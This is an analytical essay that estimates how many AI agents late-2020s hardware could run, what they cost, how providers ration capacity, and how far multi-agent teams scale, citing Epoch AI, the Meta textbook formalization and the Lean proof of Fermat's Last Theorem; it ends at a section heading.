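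If one chip runs 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, as in the AgentPerf results, the total of 1.9 billion agents requires about 33 million chips. The total for Claude Fable 5 works out to only one or two agents on each of those chips. Figures for closed models are less certain because their developers do not publish the models' size and design. Epoch AI wrote in May that it knew little about the architecture of the leading closed models, or how much that architecture differed from Kimi K2.6's.

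In the May model, the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could run about 170 million agents with medium-length contexts, and capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. At that rate, the number would reach just under 2 billion by the end of 2027, close to the 1.9 billion estimate. This is weak confirmation because the two estimates cover different sets of chips and different AI models, but it makes a tenfold error look unlikely for AI models of this kind.

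Li and Bye also compared the agents with human workers by hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so 1.9 billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The comparison doesn't account for how much gets done in those hours, and an agent can do more in an hour than a person or spend the hour on a mistake.

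Li and Bye describe what the hardware could support, but much of that hardware may come into use later than they assume. Companies still have to build data centres for the chips. It is also uncertain whether enough people will want so many agents at the prices companies charge.

### Estimates that count workers instead

A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's computers could do as much human work as 7 million "digital workers". It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person would need for a day's work.

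Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many tokens OpenAI processed each day. The first was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, which could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day if each token takes 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations. The second estimate, based on ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day, was about 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

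The number of tokens in a human workday is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may achieve more than a token from a model. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined the approaches into its estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

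The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Li and Bye avoid that question by counting sessions, which makes their number less uncertain but also less informative about output. The METR figures give a rough way to convert sessions into days of human work. An agent that writes 60 tokens a second all day produces 5.2 million tokens, or between 0.65 and 6.5 workdays at GPT-5's rate. The conversion applies only to tasks that the model can do.

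Another way to estimate the number of agents is to divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs about a million billion operations a second, OpenAI's chips for running models had the computing power of about 100,000 brains in 2025, roughly a seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

Another approach assumes that the computers that trained a model will later run it. As a rough example, suppose GPT-4's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days. The computers then perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If each token takes 10¹² operations, they can generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies of the model at ten tokens a second each. This method can be extended to future models, including human-level AI, because forecasts of training runs are available. But it treats arithmetic as the only limit. When generating tokens, a chip usually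 spends longer reading memory than computing, so the estimate will be too high for agents with long contexts unless it allows for the chips' idle time.

The number of copies also means little without their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed. This could also be expressed as 50 million copies at human speed. Supervising a million fast agents is very different from supervising 50 million slow ones, even if both groups produce the same amount of text.

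### The capacity available to each person

Dividing 1.9 billion agents among 8.3 billion people gives each person 0.23 running agents. A person with 1,000 agents could keep each one active for 0.023% of the day, or about 20 seconds. At 60 tokens a second, an agent would write about 1,200 tokens in that time, including reasoning and tool calls. One 45-second check of the kind that OpenClaw agents make every half hour would use more than two days' allowance. On the most capable models, each agent would have between 0.3 and 1.8 seconds a day.

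Agents will go mainly to people and companies that can pay for them, so an equal division is useful only for comparison. If the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States had all 1.9 billion agents, each would have 19 running at once, or 1,000 that each worked for 27 minutes a day. Jensen Huang plans for Nvidia, a company with 75,000 employees, to have 7.5 million agents running around the clock. They would use 0.4% of the capacity if they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and between 4% and 25% if they ran on the most capable models. The hardware of 2027 could therefore support very large numbers of agents for some people, but not for everyone.

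### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI projected in May that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate will grow 3.4-fold a year if model size and context length stay fixed. More recent growth has been faster. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' computing power at 8-bit precision, a common measure of arithmetic speed, grew 2.6-fold.

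The figures differ because they measure different things. The 4.6 is based on an index that Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which rates chips by their memory and how fast they communicate with one another, as well as by arithmetic. Memory and communication speed matter a great deal for agents. For example, the GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, and SemiAnalysis found that this allowed up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

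There is also a case for expecting slower growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. According to Epoch AI, total computing capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But the total is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, its growth will gradually fall towards the same rate. Only better memory, networking and software could then keep the capacity for agents growing faster than that.

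The next table shows how long each of a person's 1,000 agents could run per day at these three rates. It starts from 1.9 billion agents at the end of 2027 and keeps the world's population constant.

| End of year | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 3.4 times a year | 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2028 | 49 seconds | 67 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 2030 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 32 minutes |
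| 2032 | 32 minutes | 2.5 hours | 11 hours |
| 2034 | 3.4 hours | All day | All day |

Everyone on earth could have 1,000 agents, each making a 45-second check every half hour, by early 2031 at the fastest growth rate, by late 2031 at 3.4-fold annual growth and by early 2033 at the slowest rate. All the agents could run continuously by 2033, 2034 or 2037, respectively.

The later rows depend on chips becoming far more efficient. At 61,400 agents per megawatt, running 1,000 agents continuously for each person would draw 135 terawatts, 45 times what Masayoshi Son expects all AI data centres to need in 2040. The 4.6-fold growth was also measured over a single year, during which a new generation of chips spread. It would have to continue for more than five years after 2027 for the last column to reach "all day".

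### The assumptions that matter most

With growth of 3.4 times a year, changing an assumption in a way that cuts the number of agents to about a third delays the dates by about a year. The other assumptions can therefore be compared by how far they shift the dates.

The choice of model matters most. DeepSeek V4 Pro allows 11 to 63 times as many agents as the most capable models, which is equivalent to two to three and a half years of growth. Models that need less hardware are not necessarily far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 about level with GPT-5's performance the previous August. Someone who accepts the abilities of nine months ago can therefore have many more agents than someone who wants the best. Epoch AI expects small models to keep catching up quickly, so the hardware needed for any given ability should keep falling. The most capable models may still need as much hardware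 as before, since developers can use the improvements to build bigger ones.

The share of chips that run agents matters less, but the 1.9 billion figure is based on all of the hardware running agents, with none set aside for training, chatbots or search. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models. For a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the total would serve paying customers. If agents had only 20% of the chips, 380 million could run at once, and each of a person's 1,000 agents would have four seconds a day instead of 20. That would push the dates back by about 16 months.

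Speed makes little difference by comparison. Lowering it to 20 tokens a second raised the GB300's capacity from 61,400 to 91,507 agents per megawatt, if the 61,400 figure was for 60 tokens a second. That gain equals about four months of growth, but each agent then takes three times as long to write the same text.

The length of agents' contexts could change the result almost as much as the choice of model, and it is likely to keep changing. Artificial Analysis plans to extend its test sessions to a million tokens, about eight times the present maximum. Summaries and subagents can keep contexts shorter, but they lose some detail. In Epoch AI's May model, lengthening the context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts output to one fortieth. If typical contexts lengthened that much over three years, the drop in output would cancel out capacity growth of 3.4 times a year.

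## What an agent costs and who gets capacity when it is short

At late-2026 prices, an hour of an agent's work costs about five dollars on one of the most capable models and about one dollar on a small one. A large company can afford thousands of agents at those prices, but someone on an ordinary income can afford only a few. When chips are short, AI companies also limit how much each customer can use.

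### The cost of an agent-hour

An agent's owner pays for tokens, tools and hosting:

cost of an agent-hour = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price + tools + hosting

New input is text the model has not yet processed, such as a request or search results. Cached input is the earlier part of the context, which costs much less because the provider still has its KV cache.

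Suppose an agent finishes four jobs in an hour, each taking 25 steps. Every step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, including 500 that the model wrote. Over the hour, the agent takes in 200,000 new tokens, rereads 2.4 million from the cache and writes 50,000. Its input averages 26,000 tokens a step, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 25,000 for coding agents. It also runs 20 web searches, for which Anthropic charges one cent each.

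The table's prices for Fable 5.2, a leading model, come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and its prices for Haiku 4.5, a small model, come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. The price of new input includes a 25% surcharge for caching it for five minutes.

| Item | Amount in the hour | Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 tokens | $0.25 | $2.00 |
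| Cached input | 2,400,000 tokens | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| Output | 50,000 tokens | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| Web searches | 20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Hosting | 1 hour | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Total | | $1.02 | $4.76 |

Without the cache, the hour would cost about $23 on Fable. The cache matters more with longer contexts. In *Two Meters*, a September 2026 blog post, the developer paddo priced 8,002 turns of work with Fable 5, an earlier model, and found that cached input made up 67% of the bill. Anthropic then cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, which would have halved the cost of the same turns.

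At the rates in the table, 1,000 agents that each work one minute a day cost $17 a day on Haiku or $79 on Fable. If they work nonstop, they cost about $24,000 a day on Haiku or $114,000 on Fable. Agents that work in short bursts can cost more per minute of work, because their cached context expires between bursts. If an agent with 24,000 tokens of context wakes every half hour, Fable has to process the whole context again each time, which costs 24 cents instead of half a cent. The owner can pay a higher price to cache the context for an hour, so that it is still cached when the agent next wakes.

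A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Franzen reported that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test. Opus 5.5 at its highest effort level averaged $12.82 for nearly the same score, even though its input and output tokens cost half as much. Fable at its highest effort level cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one level down.

### Son's agent for 40 yen a month

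Masayoshi Son's price for each SoftBank agent is 40 yen a month, or about 27 US cents. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, according to Epoch AI, so 27 cents buys about 67,000 output tokens, with nothing left to pay for input. At 35 tokens a second, the model would write them in 32 minutes, which is about a minute a day. If input, searches and hosting are included, as in the example above, 27 cents pays for 16 minutes a month on Haiku and less than four on Fable.

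The price is therefore believable for an agent that is nearly always idle. An agent that wrote nonstop for 30 days at Kimi's price would cost about $363, roughly 1,300 times Son's price. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the average Epoch AI has measured for a fixed level of ability, the gap would close in nearly three years.

### Demand against supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It based the tenfold figure on the number of tokens Google processed and on an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. At these rates, the ratio of demand to capacity roughly triples each year. If capacity instead keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as Li measured more recently, the ratio still roughly doubles each year.

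There was no overall shortage of tokens. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's newest chips alone could process that many with a model as large as Kimi K2.6 if contexts were short or medium in length. A shortage was more likely with long contexts, which agents often have.

Apple and Meta, both heavy users, were far below the 100 continuously running agents per employee that Jensen Huang expects, which gives some idea of how much demand could grow. Epoch AI cited reports that Apple let some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. In the example above, that pays for 63 agent-hours on Fable, or fewer than three agents running around the clock. On Haiku it pays for 294 agent-hours, or about 12 agents. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimated this at about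 a million output tokens per employee per day, which one agent would write in 20 hours of the example's work.

Epoch AI then estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the newest Nvidia chips could supply 500 million a second.

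Agents already use about five times as many tokens as people do on OpenRouter, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026). OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's tokens, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, so the ratio may differ elsewhere. The gap in spending is likely to be smaller, because much of what agents use is cached input. In the example hour, cached input makes up 91% of the tokens but only 10% of the cost on Fable.

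### Why cheaper agents can raise total spending

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that slower rate, Son's nonstop agent would be nearly five years away instead of three.

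Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary a great deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, whose cost probably falls more slowly. Another reader asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss.

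Total spending rises if people buy enough extra work to outweigh the lower price. The Lisbon traveller might pay for one flight search at a dollar, but at a cent she could have an agent search every hour until she leaves. Customers also move to better models instead of keeping the savings. Fable's price for new input fell by only 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so someone who always uses the latest version benefits much less from the 13-fold fall.

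Spending on AI has risen quickly so far. Li and Bye wrote that the leading developers' revenues were growing about fivefold a year. If the price of everything they sold had also fallen 13-fold a year, the amount of AI work customers bought would have grown 65-fold a year. The real increase is probably smaller, since many customers pay for the newest models. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

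### Memory, electricity and construction

Spending more money cannot quickly add computing capacity if factories and power stations are already at their limits. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and computing, explained why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory makers want to expand but lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which they make chips. Only a handful of companies can build these factories, and all are fully booked. The makers of gas turbines, which could power new data centres, had faced flat demand for a decade and could not suddenly multiply their output.

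The memory shortage also affects people who have no agents. Heim expected AI chips to take much of the supply, which would raise memory prices and make smartphones more expensive the following year. People who would reach their agents through a cheap phone may therefore have to pay more for it.

The electricity estimates in the table assume that all agents run DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips, at the 61,400 agents per megawatt that Wccftech reported. That figure covers only the AI chips, so the estimates include an assumed extra 50% for cooling, networking and other equipment.

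| Agents | Running at once | Power for AI chips | Power with 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's planned 7.5 million, nonstop | 7.5 million | 0.12 gigawatts | 0.18 gigawatts |
| All that the hardware of 2025 to 2027 could run | 1.9 billion | 31 gigawatts | 46 gigawatts |
| One for every person, nonstop | 8.3 billion | 135 gigawatts | 203 gigawatts |
| 1,000 for every person, with a 45-second check every half hour | 208 billion | 3,400 gigawatts | 5,100 gigawatts |

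By comparison, all the AI chips sold by early 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Anthropic has projected that the US AI industry alone will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The last row of the table exceeds the three terawatts that Son expects all AI data centres to need in 2040, even though each agent works only 36 minutes a day.

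A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Under the table's assumptions, it could run 41 million agents at once. If the building and its equipment last five years, each agent costs about 2.4 cents an hour, not counting research, idle time or profit. An agent on a leading model such as Claude Fable 5 needs roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware, so it costs between 75 cents and $1.50 an hour. Much of the price difference between small and leading models therefore comes from the amount of hardware they use.

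Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that companies had bought chips equal to 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in use if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks, but it can do that only where a building and a power supply are ready.

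### How companies ration capacity

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude complained that they had reached their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster during peak hours. It also stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Heim told Scientific American that flat rates fail for AI because a customer who uses it ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. He thought companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product, though he expected prices to rise eventually.

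By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI attributed the increase mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* shows how the company divides capacity among individual customers. The Pro plan costs $20 a month. Max costs $100 for five times as much usage as Pro, and Ultra costs $200 for ten times as much per week. Usage per dollar is the same on all three, so a subscriber who wants more agents pays proportionally more. Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use Fable, while Max subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on it. Max subscribers also get priority when traffic is high.

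Most people get a smaller model unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic made Sonnet 5 the default for its Free and Pro plans when it released the model in June (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). ChatGPT's automatic setting chooses a model based on the question. Heim suggested that simple questions don't need a leading model.

Developers, who pay by the token, ration themselves in a similar way. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers moved easier tasks from leading models to cheap open ones during 2026, and that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew sevenfold between March and August. Developers can also pay according to how soon they need an answer. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which returns results later. Fable's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. An agent that looks for flights overnight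 could use batch processing, but one that negotiates with a hotel while its owner waits probably couldn't.

### Armies of agents for a few

At the prices in the example, 1,000 agents running nonstop cost about $42 million a year on Fable and $9 million on Haiku. Large companies and very rich people can pay that, but capacity would run out before many of them had 1,000 agents each. If the hardware of 2025 to 2027 ran only the most capable models, it could support 30 to 170 million agents. That would be enough to give 1,000 each to 30,000 to 170,000 people, or at most two in every 100,000 worldwide, and nobody else would have any.

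The first large groups of agents will probably belong to AI companies, which can use their own computing capacity before selling the rest. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Heim cited reports that about 60% of AI companies' computing went to research and development instead of serving customers. These companies also pay only what an agent costs to run, which is less than they charge customers.

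Most people will probably still have capable agents. Epoch AI predicts that in a shortage, ordinary users will switch to smaller models, which keep catching up, while the largest ones go to valuable work such as programming. If the price of the same ability kept falling 13-fold a year, the tokens that cost $4.48 in the example hour on Fable would cost about 34 cents after one year and three cents after two. People with less money would then be a year or two behind, which would matter little for finding a museum's opening hours but could matter when the traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's newer one.

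Owners can also save the leading model for the hardest steps. Franzen described a setup in which a cheaper model does the work and calls on Fable when it gets stuck. This would let people with modest budgets have more agents. The rich could do the same, so it would not by itself narrow the gap in how many agents people have.

### The case for a glut

Companies could also build more capacity than anyone has useful work for. Li and Bye assumed that a fifth of the hardware built through 2027 would serve paying customers at current prices, and calculated that it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand would have to grow much faster than it has, or companies would have to leave some of the hardware idle or sell its output at lower prices.

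The assumption that prices stay at current levels is generous. If all prices fell 47% a quarter, the average rate in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the same work would bring in only about $110 to $220 billion by the end of 2027. Average prices would fall less if customers were willing to pay more for new and better models.

Customers may not find enough work that agents can do well. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The same month, it wrote that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Both can be true, because customers may want many more agents for programming but have little use for them elsewhere. Heim pointed out that AI companies cannot forecast demand well enough to build exactly the capacity they need, and that unused data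 centres are very expensive.

A glut of capacity would hurt the companies that built the data centres but help people who want many agents. Once a data centre exists, its owner is better off selling capacity at any price above the running cost than leaving the chips idle. For an agent that runs an efficient model nonstop, the running cost is about $22 a year, or $1.80 a month. That is still nearly seven times Son's price. If a thousand agents each made a 45-second check every half hour, an average of 25 would be running at once, and the thousand would cost about $550 a year in total.

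## Dividing work among many agents and when adding more stops helping

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In controlled experiments on other tasks, however, small teams sometimes did 70% worse than a single agent. Whether more agents help depends mostly on whether the work divides into pieces that agents can finish separately, and on how easily someone can check those pieces.

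### Ways to organise a team

In the simplest team, several copies of an agent work on the same request without communicating, and a program collects their answers. If three copies of the Lisbon traveller's agent each planned the whole trip, she would get three itineraries. The copies need no coordination, but they repeat one another's work and never correct one another's mistakes.

An orchestrator gives each agent a different piece of the work. In Claude Code, for example, a lead agent can assign research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). The orchestrator can become a bottleneck because every result has to pass through its context. Adding levels of agents spreads that load. If each agent directs ten others, three levels below the top contain 1,110 agents in total, and none of them deals with more than 11 others. But an instruction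 from the top then passes through two intermediaries before it reaches a worker, and each summary on the way back up loses some detail.

Agents can also work as equals. In a debate, each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own. On larger jobs, equals usually share a set of files. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes 20 equal coding agents that had to lock shared material before changing it. They waited for locks or forgot to release them, and together achieved only as much as two or three agents. Looser locking didn't solve the problem, because the agents made small, safe edits and avoided the hard tasks. Having planners divide up the project and workers each take one task did solve it.

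A shared task board lists the open tasks, which of them depend on others, and which ones agents have claimed. Agents choose tasks from the board, so no orchestrator has to keep the whole project in its context. Large projects often combine a board with a hierarchy.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

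### One job from specification to merging

Researchers at Meta used a total of 30,000 agents over a week, not all running at once, to translate a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $100,000, or a little over three dollars per agent.

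A theorem in the book went through these stages:

1. Specification. A language model chose 340 important theorems and definitions as targets, so the researchers could measure progress by something other than the amount of code.
2. Division. A "sketcher" agent took a chapter and wrote all its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with placeholders where the proofs should go.
3. Parallel work. A "prover" agent took the theorem and tried to fill in its proof, working on its own copy of the code. If the statement was wrong, the prover could correct it or report the problem on a shared list.
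4. Checking. Lean checked the proof. One reviewer agent compared the statement with the textbook and another examined the quality of the code. Either could send the work back or reject it.
5. Merging. Approved work joined a queue. Software added one submission at a time to the main version, after testing that the whole project still worked.

The agents reached all 340 targets, but the queue for merging their work slowed them down. Submissions waited so long that the main version had often changed before their turn, and the agents then had to repair their work and queue again. Gloeckle and colleagues list about 3,300 agents as successful. If each merged its work once, the queue handled one submission every three minutes, day and night. Adding provers would only have lengthened the queue. A better solution is to test several submissions together and split up the batch only if the test fails.

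Some agents also spent time on mathematics that the project didn't need. The researchers had to change the agents' instructions before a cleanup began.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of communication

The merge queue is an example of a limit that applies to any divided job. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and N agents do it, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

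Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be divided among agents. Ten agents need 5 hours for the indivisible part and 9.5 for the rest, so they finish 6.9 times as fast. A thousand agents need about 5 hours and 6 minutes. Adding more agents can't reduce the time below 5 hours, so the job can never be done more than 20 times as fast.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
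|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

The law applies to a job of fixed size. People with more agents may take on bigger jobs, such as translating an app into 100 languages rather than five. The indivisible part then becomes a smaller share of the work, so a large team is more useful.

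Work is also hard to divide when one piece depends on another. FormaTheoria, a project led from Tsinghua University, translated four theorems about finite groups into Lean. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the network of results behind one theorem had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and agents could prove each one only after those it depended on, they would need at least 458 rounds, with an average of 66 statements in each. Even an unlimited number of agents could then be only 66 times faster than one. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster. FormaTheoria still made only one change at a time when changes could affect the whole project.

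Agents can avoid some of this waiting if they agree on the statements first. Lean lets an agent use a theorem that nobody has proved yet, so agents can work on many levels of a chain at once. If a statement turns out to be false, the agents have to redo everything that relied on it.

Communication gets more expensive as a team grows. If every agent talks to every other, N agents need N(N − 1)/2 links:

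| Agents | Links if all talk to each other | Links if all talk only to one lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

If each of 1,000 agents sent the others one message of 200 tokens, every agent would have to read about 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so one round of messages would cost about $1,600 across all the agents. With a task board, each agent reads only the entries about its own task.

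### Experiments on team size

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: independent copies, an orchestrator with subagents, a debate among equals, and a hybrid in which subagents could also message one another. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Members of a team therefore had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

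The percentages for teams in the table are changes relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, for example, success rose from 35% to 63%, a gain of 81%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Orchestrator, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 32% | Debate, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 63% | Debate, +6% | Independent, −11% |
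| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Orchestrator, −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks on a grid and crafting them. Teams used up their tokens on messages and assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

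Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which was the study's best-supported result. This suggests that a team's advantage on any given task will shrink as models improve, although people may then give teams harder tasks.

Errors spread differently in each arrangement. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination, setting the single agent at 1. The estimate was 17.2 for independent copies, 7.8 for debates, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrators. Wrong answers did not rise in proportion. Independent copies succeeded on 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for single agents, 46% for orchestrators and 48% for debates.

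Orchestrators helped because they checked results before combining them. With an orchestrator, agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. The rate of misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator alone to 12.4% in the hybrid design, where subagents could also message one another.

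Doubling a team roughly tripled the number of turns the agents took. With a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four each had too little left for their own reasoning. Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size when the agents debated, and gained little beyond five agents when they had an orchestrator.

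*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number when agents built web applications. Token use per agent fell until a team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Tokens per agent measure computing use, however, so a team of eight might not produce the best application or finish it soonest.

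Neither result shows that eight agents is a general limit. Kim and colleagues tested whether a team uses a fixed budget better than one agent does, but people who add agents usually also spend more on tokens. Their tasks were also short, which left little time for a team to make up for the effort of getting organised.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and generated about six billion output tokens.

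The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. The project succeeded after the researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, moved it to Prove2Me, a task board his group had designed. Prove2Me linked each theorem to the smaller ones it depended on, and agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready. It also kept a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents could find and reuse existing results.

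Peng occasionally set the agents' priorities, for example by telling them to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Before working on a statement, agents usually had others check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's plan, and the second agent gave up that route.

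Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described the later run with 1,000 agents, which had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing the work. One lead agent divided the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Hardware had become an obstacle before coordination did. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the final run, each agent had its own small virtual machine.

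The 1,000 agents finished about nine times as fast as the earlier team. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, their output comes to about $80,000, compared with $240,000 for the earlier team's, excluding input tokens.

Team size does not explain all of the improvement. The second team ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first project. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large but only nine times as fast, even with those advantages. Each of the 1,000 agents also wrote about 2 million tokens, more than 400 times the budget of an entire team in Kim and colleagues' experiments. That left far more room for reasoning and coordination.

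### The classification of finite simple groups

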